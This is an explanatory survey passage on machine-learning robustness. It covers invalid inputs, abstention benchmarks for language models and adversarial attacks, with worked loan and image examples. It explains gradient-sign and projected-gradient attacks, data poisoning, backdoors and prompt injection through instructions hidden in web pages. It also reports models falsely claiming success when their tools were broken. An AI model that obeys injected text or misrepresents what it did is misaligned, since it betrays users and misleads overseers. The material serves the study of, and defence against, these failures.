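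In one network with 52 neurons, the first 100 valid tests from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons, a coverage of 0.692. Adding the first 100 invalid tests activated six more and raised coverage to 0.808. In an ordinary program that checks its inputs, invalid inputs run only the code that checks for and reports errors, so they can't raise coverage of the main code. A network usually has no separate part for errors, and the same neurons process valid and invalid inputs. Across all the networks, generators and coverage measures, invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of comparisons.

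The 42% figure is probably too high if "invalid" means that people can't recognise the digit. It comes from a kind of validator that Riccio and Tonella later found to reject many legible images. For handwritten digits from DLFuzz, their human assessors accepted every image they agreed on, while the DAIV validator accepted only 37%. A validator's verdicts also depend on the generative model it uses. With an autoencoder, Dola and colleagues' validator rejected fewer than half of DLFuzz's handwritten digits for every network, but with PixelCNN++ it rejected all of them.

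A weaker version of the coverage result still holds. Test inputs unlike the training data can raise neuron coverage, whether or not people can read them, so higher coverage doesn't show that the tests check the network more thoroughly on the inputs it is meant for.

### Rejecting, recovering and degrading safely

Even a perfect validator would not determine what the system should do with an invalid input. A lender that detects a suspicious income could reject the application, try to recover the true income, or switch to a safer way of operating until someone has investigated.

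Rejection is the simplest to build. Dola and colleagues sketch a "defensive" network, a wrapper that runs the validator first and returns an error instead of a prediction if the input fails, much as a square-root function raises an exception for a negative number. But rejection creates extra work. Suppose, as before, that a database fault stores half of the high earners as low earners. Three quarters of all applicants then have a low recorded income, and a third of those records are wrong. If the lender can't tell which ones, it has to send all of them to a loan officer, and two thirds of the records the officer reviews will be correct.

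A lender may also want to refer valid applications to a person. Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1 and a referral, which settles the case, costs 0.1. Referral is then worthwhile for any group in which the model is wrong more than 10% of the time. With clean data, the lender would refer all the low earners, for whom the model is wrong 40% of the time, and none of the high earners, for whom it is wrong 5% of the time. The average cost per applicant would fall from 0.225 to 0.075. This policy is sensible, but it deals with uncertainty about the outcome, which is present even when every record is accurate.

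Recovery avoids the extra work but can introduce new errors. The lender might estimate each suspicious income from the applicant's job title. Suppose this corrects every misrecorded high earner but also turns a tenth of the true low earners into high earners. Accuracy is then 0.765, close to the 0.775 on clean data and well above the 0.55 under the fault. But the share of applicants who receive a loan and default rises from 2.5% to 5.5%. A wrong estimate also looks like any other number once it is in the database, so the lender should record which incomes it estimated.

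SelfOracle is designed to help a car degrade safely. When the reconstruction error rises, the car can hand control to the driver or move to a safe state. Stocco and colleagues tested it in 72 simulated drives with rain, snow and darkness that were absent from the driving network's training data. SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. The missed 23% are the more serious failures, but false alarms add up quickly. At ten images a second, a false alarm on one normal image in 10,000 would mean between three and four false alarms an hour. Degrading safely also requires an available safe state, and while a car can usually pull over and a loan decision can usually wait, an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

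In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) count recovery from temporary failure as part of robustness. Their example is a four-legged robot that misses a step on a staircase and regains its footing without damage. On this view, a system can make a mistake on a bad input and still count as robust if it limits the consequences. Testing the model's individual predictions would not show whether the system does this, so testers would have to examine the whole system over time.

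### Language models and unanswerable questions

A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, accepts almost anything a user types. But some questions have no correct direct answer because they leave out something essential or assume something false. Abstaining, or declining to give a definite answer, is the equivalent of rejecting an invalid input.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without mentioning the dog's weight. The researchers created others by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics problems. They counted a response as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, added a caveat or pointed out what was wrong. The benchmark also includes valid questions whose answers have changed since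 training, but these have more to do with concept drift.

Model size made almost no difference, even between the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama. Reasoning models, which go through intermediate steps before answering, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt, but their final answers were still definite. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards these models for giving clear answers to questions that always have one. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports part of this account with its finding that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but still fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

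These findings don't establish a fixed limit on what language models can do. The models tested are now at least a year old, and an instruction describing when to abstain improved the results. The measurements are also somewhat noisy, because another language model judged the responses and matched human annotators 88% of the time.

When a question has a false premise, a model can correct the premise instead of rejecting the question. The grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) use the example of whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. A model passes if it refuses to answer, questions the premise, or corrects the premise and then answers. A single abstention score may therefore not distinguish models that turn users away from models that help them ask a better question.

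A model can fail on questions with false premises even if it is not generally reckless or cautious. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a commercially deployed on-device model abstained on only 30.9% of 110 such questions and invented answers to the rest. The model refused just 0.7% of 150 answerable questions.

Artificial test questions may make the task too easy, because their wording can reveal the flaw. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) avoids this by using real questions from an internet forum, half of which rest on a false assumption. When asked directly whether each question was sound, four of five models separated the sound questions from the flawed ones with scores of 0.64 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, and the fifth did worse than chance. Signals inside the models separated the two groups better than anything the models wrote, so the models contained some relevant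 information that didn't reach their answers.

Many language models also receive input from tools such as web browsers, which can break. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training in which developers disabled tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. OpenAI classified a response as deceptive if it misrepresented what the model had done or concluded. With broken browsing tools, it classified 11% of the new reasoning model's responses as deceptive, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3. When questions about an image arrived without the image, the rates were 9% and 87%.

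On AbstentionBench, the share of unanswerable questions the model declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%. The larger improvements came in situations that closely resembled the training, although this comparison is rough because the tests use different measures. The developer ran all of these tests itself.

Abstaining more often is not always an improvement. A version of AbstentionBench used in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) has 8,220 prompts, of which 44.7% are unanswerable. A model that always abstained would handle all the unanswerable prompts correctly, but it would also refuse every question it could have answered.

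Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure both sides of this trade-off in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. With the help of language models, they wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers. They gave eight recent models two versions of each question, one with the correct answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions included an option to abstain. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions when the correct answer was present and 2.1% when it was missing. For ChatGPT Astra, the rates were 63.0% and 74.1%. Across the eight models, removing the correct answer raised abstention by an average of about five percentage points.

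Always abstaining would be right on half of these questions. ChatGPT Astra was right on 54%, but the other seven models scored between 27% and 46% and would have done better by never answering. Wilcox and colleagues count abstaining as an error when the correct answer is on the list, but the questions are very specific, and a model that doesn't know a finding has good reason to abstain. No Arctic scientist checked the questions, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 74.1% of the questions with invalid options, but this is weak evidence that it can recognise them, because it also abstained on 63.0% of the questions with valid options. The difference of 11 points is better evidence.

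## How adversarial attacks exploit a lack of robustness

In an evasion attack, someone feeds a trained model an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong. For example, a loan applicant who earns 29,500 might write 30,500 on the form to get just over the model's cutoff. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe attacks on spam filters from 2004 and credit two research groups with independently discovering an effective way to attack neural networks in 2013.

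The loan applicant has only one number to change, but an attacker who wants an image classifier to fail can change thousands of pixels. Almost all slight changes leave the classifier's answer the same, so the attacker has to search for one that makes it fail.

### The search for the worst change

Given an input x with the true label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that does the following:

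maximize L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to lower the loss, L, on a fixed set of data. An attacker leaves those weights unchanged and alters the input, within a perturbation budget ε, to raise L.

The zero-one loss is a poor guide in the search for an adversarial input, because it stays at 0 until the predicted label flips, so the attacker can't tell whether a change is helping. Attackers usually prefer a loss that depends on the probability p that the model assigns to the true label, such as −log p. If a change lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6, the predicted label may stay the same, but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the attacker knows to continue in that direction.

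Researchers mostly measure the size of an attacker's change to an input in one of two ways. The ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value in the input. In an image with 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, turning one black pixel white has an ℓ2 size of 1 and an ℓ∞ size of 1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 also has an ℓ2 size of 1, but its ℓ∞ size is only 0.01. A limit on the ℓ∞ size therefore lets the attacker change every pixel, provided that no pixel changes much.

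*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) also describes a version of the search without a budget, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. For the applicant who earns 29,500, that change is 500. An attack with a budget can succeed only if the budget is at least as large as this smallest change. In image applications, researchers usually also require every pixel to stay within its legal range. Otherwise, a defender could spot some adversarial examples by checking for impossible brightness values.

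### The gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

If the attacker knows the model's weights, calculus provides a shortcut. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇L, is a list with one number per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The same procedure that calculates gradients during training can calculate this one cheaply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed using only its signs:

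x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y))

Suppose an image has three pixels, the gradient is (0.5, −0.1, 0.2) and the budget is 0.02. The attacker makes the first and third pixels brighter by 0.02 and the second darker by 0.02. If the gradient stayed constant, the loss would rise by 0.02 × (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.016, and no other change within the ℓ∞ budget would raise it more. The method uses only the sign of each slope because an ℓ∞ budget allows the full change to every pixel. With an ℓ2 budget, a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others, so the attacker would change the pixels in proportion to their slopes.

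Goodfellow and colleagues applied the method to the image classifier GoogLeNet and changed its classification of a photograph with a budget of 0.007, the size of the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image file can record. In another test, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples made from a standard set of handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%, so its confidence scores would not have revealed the attack.

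In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input changes, and a single large step can overshoot. Suppose the loss rises as a pixel gets brighter by up to 0.04 and then falls steeply. With a budget of 0.1, the gradient sign method jumps straight to 0.1 and may leave the loss lower than before. Projected gradient descent avoids this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

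x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α × sign(∇L(x(t), y))]

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. If a pixel starts at 0.500 with a budget of 0.02 and a step takes it to 0.523, the projection returns it to 0.520. In the overshooting example, an attack with steps of 0.02 would reach the peak at 0.04 and stay close to it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents the gradient sign method as a one-step attempt at the maximization and the repeated version as a more powerful one. The word "descent" is confusing because the attacker wants to raise the loss, but raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

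Testers summarize the outcome of such attacks as robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model classifies correctly even after the worst change found within the budget. In the earlier example, overstatements of up to 1,000 lowered the loan model's accuracy by 0.03, so its robust accuracy is 0.775 − 0.03 = 0.745.

The word "found" matters in this definition because a failed search doesn't prove that no harmful change exists. For example, the loan model's prediction is constant on either side of the cutoff, so the gradient is zero for practically every applicant and the gradient sign method leaves every income unchanged. A tester who relied on that method would report a robust accuracy of 0.775, even though a small change in income would flip the prediction for any applicant near the cutoff.

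### A linear example

The effect of many small changes is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose such a model has 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. It assigns one label if the total score is positive and another if it is negative. An image has a score of +1, and the attacker can change each input by at most 0.02 (an ℓ∞ limit), or about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

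The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but the 10,000 changes together lower it by 2, from +1 to −1, which flips the label. Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that, in general, the attacker can move the score by ε × m × n, where ε is the size of the change to each input, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. The ℓ∞ size of the change does not depend on n, so the attacker can move the score further in a model with more inputs while staying within the same ℓ∞ limit.

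Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.02. Each input still moves the score by 0.0002, but the movements mostly cancel out. The standard deviation of the total change is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, so the score typically stays between 0.98 and 1.02. To flip the label, the total change would have to be 50 standard deviations from its average, which has a probability of less than one in 10^500.

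| Change to each of the 10,000 inputs | ℓ∞ size | Effect on the score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 against the weight | 0.02 | −2 | −1 |
| 0.02 up or down at random | 0.02 | Typically ±0.02 | About 0.98 to 1.02 |
| 0.02, against the weight for 80% of inputs and with it for 20% | 0.02 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

The last row shows that the attacker doesn't need perfect knowledge of the model. Getting the direction right for more than 75% of the inputs is enough to flip this label, so an attacker could work from a different model whose weights mostly have the same signs. Choosing directions by coin toss won't come close to 75%, because the share of right directions averages 50% with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point.

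Goodfellow and colleagues ran this kind of attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on adversarial ones with a budget of 0.25. For a linear classifier with two labels, the gradient sign method finds the worst possible change exactly. The budget is a quarter of the full brightness range, but each pixel in these images essentially records either ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits. To a human observer, the pattern that the attack added did not seem related to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

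### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Neural networks aren't linear, but they show a similar contrast. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that random noise changes the answers of most networks in practical use only if it is very strong, whereas an attacker can find a tiny change to virtually any input that makes the network answer differently. In most directions, the nearest input that the network labels differently is far away, but in a few it is very close.

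Whether the linear model is robust to changes of 0.02 therefore depends on how the changes are chosen. Random noise of this size from a camera's sensor would practically never cause an error, but an attacker making changes of the same size would cause one every time. A tester who tried a million random changes would find no failures and might conclude that the model was safe. Freiesleben and Grote's account disregards how probable a change is, so by their definition the model is not robust if the domain is every change of up to 0.02. To describe robustness to the camera's noise in the same terms, a tester would make average accuracy the target and the strength of the noise the modifier.

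The gap between the average and the worst case grows with the number of inputs, so intuitions from small tables are a poor guide to images. In the linear example, which has 10,000 inputs, the worst change moves the score 100 times as far as a typical random one, because the ratio is the square root of the number of inputs. The loan model has one input, so its ratio is 1. If an applicant who earns 29,500 makes a typing error of 1,000 in a random direction, the prediction flips half the time, while an attacker who chooses the direction can flip it every time.

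Neither average-case nor worst-case performance is the correct measure of robustness in general. A developer who prepares only for the worst case may give up accuracy to guard against changes that never happen. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) devotes a chapter to balancing the two. Vassilev and colleagues, who write about attackers, describe robustness as worst-case performance.

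### What attackers know and what they do

The gradient methods assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the model's outputs. Suppose an applicant knows that the lender's cutoff lies between 20,000 and 40,000, and the lender's website gives instant decisions. By trying 30,000 first and then halving the remaining range each time, the applicant can locate the cutoff to within 80 after eight attempts. The search is harder when a model takes thousands of input values, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model, use its weights to create adversarial examples and try those on the real model, which often works.

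Real attackers often try to fool models without using optimization. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial system for detecting phishing pages, which imitate genuine websites to steal passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimization. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

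These changes are much larger than any usual perturbation budget, so a model's robust accuracy on tiny pixel changes is little evidence of how well it handles them. Researchers favour small budgets partly because they can then safely assume that the true label hasn't changed, but a person would still recognise most blurred login pages too.

### Whether adversarial examples are invalid inputs

An altered photograph that people still recognise as a dog is valid on Riccio and Tonella's definition. Stickers on a road sign can also fool a classifier, and an image of that sign is even more clearly valid, because it is unaltered and accurately shows a real sign that any driver could read.

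The altered image of the dog can still count as valid under the broader definition, which also treats an input as invalid if its recorded values misstate what they describe. Each pixel now records slightly more or less light than the camera received, but every digital image misstates the light a little, because the file rounds each brightness to one of 256 levels. If errors of that size made an image invalid, every photograph would be invalid. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it makes no sense for a classifier to respond to changes smaller than this rounding. Larger changes to an image of a digit, such as 0.25, exceed the rounding, but the image still shows the same digit, which is all the task requires.

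The form that overstates an applicant's income by 1,000 looks as ordinary as the altered dog image, but unlike that image it is an invalid input, because the task depends on what the applicant really earns. Holding another person's picture up to a face recognition camera also produces an invalid input. Anyone can recognise a face in the image, but the system treats the image as a record of who is in front of the camera, and that record is false.

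Some attacks use meaningless inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 images of random noise and gave them to classifiers trained on handwritten digits. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above one half. One neural network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Of the images it mistook for digits, it labelled 45.3% as 5s and none as 8s. Slight random changes to a valid image, by contrast, almost never matter. The noise images are invalid by any definition, and an attacker doesn't have to search for them.

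An attacker can often make a model give a particular answer with one gradient step. Goodfellow and colleagues started with random noise and changed the pixels in the direction that raised the probability of a chosen class. With a network trained on small colour photographs in ten classes, this succeeded on 75.3% of attempts on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They also trained a network to reject random noise every time without making it worse on real digits, but it still failed on noise with a gradient step added.

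Adversarial examples therefore include both valid and invalid inputs, and an example's similarity to the training data isn't enough to determine which it is. Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial examples may come from inside or outside the training distribution, so a validator that looks for unusual inputs will miss some of them.

### Whether the IEEE definition covers attacks

The "invalid inputs" in the IEEE definition include random noise and false incomes. The altered image of a dog and the road sign with stickers are valid inputs that the model gets wrong, so the definition covers them only if an attacker counts as one of its "stressful environmental conditions". Engineers more often have heavy loads or failing hardware in mind, but applying the phrase to attackers is only a small stretch. People try to get past spam filters every day, and they are as much a part of a filter's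 environment as the volume of mail.

The opposing view is that attacks are a security problem. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe making networks robust against attacks as "a security issue", and there is a good argument for this. Engineers judge reliability by how often a failure will occur. In the linear example, random noise would cause the failure less than once in 10^500 images, and no sensible engineer would spend money on preventing it. The failure matters only because somebody might produce it on purpose, and how often that happens depends on what the attacker stands to gain, not on any property of the noise. Attacks can also be countered without changing the model. For example, a lender can ask the employer to confirm an applicant's income or limit how many trial applications a person may submit.

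This argument shows that the risk depends on attackers, but not that the weakness does. Changes of 0.02 can lower the linear model's score by 2 even if there is no attacker, and a tester can measure this without knowing who will use the model. It is reasonable to call that property a lack of robustness and to treat who could exploit it, and what that would require, as a security question. On this reading, the IEEE definition covers what evasion attacks exploit, provided that the specified conditions include deliberately chosen inputs, but it does not help estimate how likely an attack is.

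### Attacks that fit badly

Evasion attacks plausibly exploit a lack of robustness, but evasion is only one kind of attack. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by whether the attacker wants to make a system unavailable to others, make it produce wrong outputs (which they call an integrity violation) or extract private information. For generative models, which produce text or images, they add a fourth objective, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on the model's outputs. The table shows how they classify the attacks discussed here.

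| Attack | Objective | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Integrity | Control over the input |
| Data poisoning | Availability or integrity | Control over some training data |
| Model extraction | Privacy | Permission to submit queries |
| Membership inference | Privacy | Permission to submit queries |
| Prompt injection | Any of the four | Control over text that the model reads |

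#### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data instead of the trained model's inputs. Suppose the lender trains the loan model on 1,000 records of low earners, of whom 400 repaid, and 1,000 records of high earners. An attacker inserts 201 invented records of low earners who repaid. Repayment is now the majority outcome among low earners (601 of 1,201 records), so the trained model predicts repayment for everyone. Its accuracy on real applicants falls from 0.775 to 0.675. If the lender follows its predictions, the share of applicants who receive a loan and default rises from 2.5% to 32.5%.

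The poisoned model would pass any test of robustness to changed inputs. No applicant can alter its prediction by misstating an income, so it is locally robust everywhere and loses no accuracy when an attacker changes its inputs. The training procedure was not robust, because it produced a much worse model after the attacker added records that made up 9% of the final data. Zhang and colleagues' formula covers this case because it allows changes to the training data as well as to inputs. The claim about attacks is therefore true of poisoning only if the "system" includes the process that produces the model.

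In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class, so the model learns to associate the patch with that class. Anyone who later adds the patch to an image can then obtain the chosen label. The attacker creates this lack of robustness during training instead of discovering it in the finished model.

Poisoning is harder to carry out than evasion because it requires some influence over training, but systems that keep learning from their users give attackers that influence. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. In another case they describe, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day, and Microsoft took it down.

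#### Model extraction

The applicant who found the loan model's cutoff with eight queries also carried out a model extraction attack, because the model consists only of that cutoff. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers cannot use queries to copy a larger model exactly, but may be able to build a substitute that performs similarly.

An extraction attack can succeed even when every response is correct. The loan model responded to every query as the lender intended, and its responses revealed the rule. Making the model more robust to small changes in income would not have prevented this, because the attack relies on the lender letting anyone query the model as often as they like. However, extraction can lead to an attack that does exploit a lack of robustness, because an attacker who knows the model can calculate which inputs will fool it.

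#### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, an attacker who learns that a neighbour's record was used also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. One simple method works because training lowers the model's loss on the training records. The attacker submits the neighbour's true record and calculates the loss from the model's answer. If this loss is lower than the average loss on the training records, the attacker concludes that the neighbour was a patient.

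In a membership inference attack, the input is valid and the model's answer is correct, but unusually high confidence can suggest that the record was in the training data. This attack reveals little about a loan model that treats all low earners alike, whether or not their records were used in training. A model with enough capacity to memorize individual records is more vulnerable.

Vulnerability to membership inference can still be described as a lack of robustness, where the modifier is the presence of one person's record in the training data and the target is the model's outputs. Differential privacy, the main protection against such attacks, limits how much the outputs can reveal about any one record. This is a kind of stability, but it is unrelated to correctness. A model that is right about every patient can still reveal whose records it was trained on, and ignoring the training data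 would prevent this but make the model useless. Zhang and colleagues list correctness, robustness and privacy as separate conditions that a system may have to meet.

Vassilev and colleagues write that people often use "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand both security and privacy attacks. In that sense, every successful attack exploits a lack of robustness by definition. The claim is informative only if a tester could establish the lack of robustness without first knowing that the attack works.

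#### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is a harder case because a language model receives both its developers' instructions and the emails or web pages it processes as text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security problems to this shared channel, and compare it to a decades-old database flaw that let attackers insert commands into fields meant for data. Someone who controls a web page can include an instruction in it. If a user then asks the model to summarize the page, the model may carry out that instruction, for example by leaving information out of the summary. The consequences can be much worse when the model can also send emails or run programs.

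A model asked to summarize a web page can mistakenly obey an instruction in the page, even though only the user and the developer have the authority to tell it what to do. This attack doesn't require a tiny, carefully calculated change to the input. The page and the instruction can be perfectly clear to a person, and the model may also interpret the instruction correctly. The page is a valid input, since the task is to summarize web pages and some of them contain instructions.

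A model that follows instructions in a web page it was asked to summarize can be said to lack robustness if the target is how well it carries out the user's request and the modifier is the text of the page. A robust model would summarize the page equally well whatever instructions it contained. Robey similarly treats resistance to jailbreaking, in which users themselves try to get prohibited content from a model, as a third kind of robustness alongside resistance to perturbations and to distribution shifts.

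This description is accurate, but it relies on a specification that the text alone doesn't contain. The sentence "send this file to the accountant" is an order if the user writes it, but only information if it appears in someone else's email. A tester therefore has to know where each piece of text came from before deciding what the correct behaviour is, whereas the correct answer for the altered dog image is the same whoever supplied it.

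The defenses also resemble those of ordinary computer security. Vassilev and colleagues report that training models to rank instructions by their source helps, but that no current method stops every attack. They suggest that developers assume some injections will succeed and limit the damage, for example by dividing the work among several models with different permissions. If the model that reads web pages can't send emails, it may still try to follow a hidden instruction to email a user's files, but it won't be able to send them.

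## Why trained models are open to adversarial examples

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why ordinary training produces models that are open to adversarial examples. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks respond to their inputs too linearly. In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that models rely on patterns that do predict the label but can be reversed by a small change. The same year, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that any model that sometimes fails on noisy images should be expected to fail on some images very close to clean ones.

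How a developer should respond depends on what causes adversarial examples. Better training may remove them if they come from flaws in training, but if they come from patterns in the data, a more accurate model could be just as easy to attack.

### Many small effects in a nearly linear model

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are open to adversarial examples because they are close to linear over short distances. In their account, a linear model with thousands of inputs can add up thousands of tiny changes into a large one, and neural networks behave similarly because designers build them from linear or nearly linear parts, which make training easier. Researchers had first suspected that the networks were extremely nonlinear or had overfitted their training data, so that wrong answers lay in tiny pockets scattered among the right ones.

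On the linear account, any large enough step in roughly the right direction should produce an adversarial example, and that example should often fool other models too. If adversarial examples instead lay in tiny pockets, they would be hard to hit, and two separately trained networks would probably have them in different places. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 along the direction given by the gradient sign method. The network's scores changed almost linearly with step size, and it kept misclassifying the image over a wide range of steps.

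They also made adversarial examples for a deep network and tested them on two simpler models: a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near certain points and so is far from linear. When the deep network and the linear classifier both misclassified an example, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%.

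The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits made with a budget of 0.25, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. A user could therefore have detected most of the mistakes. However, RBF networks generalize poorly, and the researchers had trouble training deeper versions. Averaging the outputs of twelve ordinary networks didn't help much. An attack on the whole group still succeeded 91.1% of the time, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are quirks of individual networks.

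*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the second premise. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. The paper takes the linear explanation to require that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region. It found that they lay in different regions, and that the gradient sign direction crossed more boundaries than random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That is probably too strong, because the slope may change only slightly at each boundary, so the network could still be nearly linear across several regions.

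A more serious problem with the linear explanation is that linearity and many inputs aren't enough to make a model vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes images that are all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel. A linear classifier can tell them apart perfectly even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9, because the differences between black and white add up across pixels just as the attacker's changes do. The linear explanation therefore needs a third premise, that trained models give weight to pixels where the classes differ by less than the attacker can change each pixel.

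### Features that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues explain why models would do this. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, and robustly useful if it remains so after the worst change δ that the attacker may make to each input:

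Useful: E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Robustly useful: E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Here E is the average over the data. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its average under attack is below zero.

In an invented example, a model must tell dogs (+1) from cats (−1), which are equally common, using one of two measurements. Both measurements are normally distributed within each class, and the model predicts the class from the sign of the one it uses. The attacker can change either measurement by 0.2.

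| | Measurement A | Measurement B |
|---|---|---|
| Average for dogs and for cats | 1 and −1 | 0.1 and −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 1 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with the label | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| The same average under attack | 0.57 | −0.89 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 98% |
| Accuracy under attack | 79% | 2% |

Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours B. This is not an error, because B predicts better on unaltered data. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human" phenomenon, because people, not the data, determine which changes should be irrelevant.

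#### The mislabelled training sets

To show that real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then altered each training photograph just enough to make this network assign it to a chosen target class, and changed its label to that class. For example, a photograph that still looks like a cat to a person might now be labelled "deer". Each alteration had an ℓ2 size of at most 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a photograph, an alteration of that size changes each number by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 brightness steps.

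They trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled ones. In one version, they picked the target class at random. In the other, the target was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". They repeated both versions with photographs from nine broad groups of ImageNet classes.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet groups |
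|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result for the fixed rule is lower but is better evidence, because a network that learned from the visible shapes would have learned to call cats "deer" and been wrong about almost every test photograph. Random guessing would have been right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The new network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also occurs in real photographs of the target class.

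With random targets, the alterations might also contain faint traces of visible features. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh tested for this and found a small contribution with random targets but no evidence of one with the fixed rule. Goh and Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, independently reproduced the fixed-rule result.

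#### The robust training set

In the companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They first trained a robust network using adversarial training, which includes attacks in the training process. For each training photograph x, they took an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to x. They gave the result x's label. Since the starting photograph had nothing to do with that label, features that the robust network did not use should no longer have predicted it.

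They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, with no attacks. As a control, they built another set the same way, but with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. All the figures below are for the original CIFAR-10 test photographs.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original set | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
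| Ordinary, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original set | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

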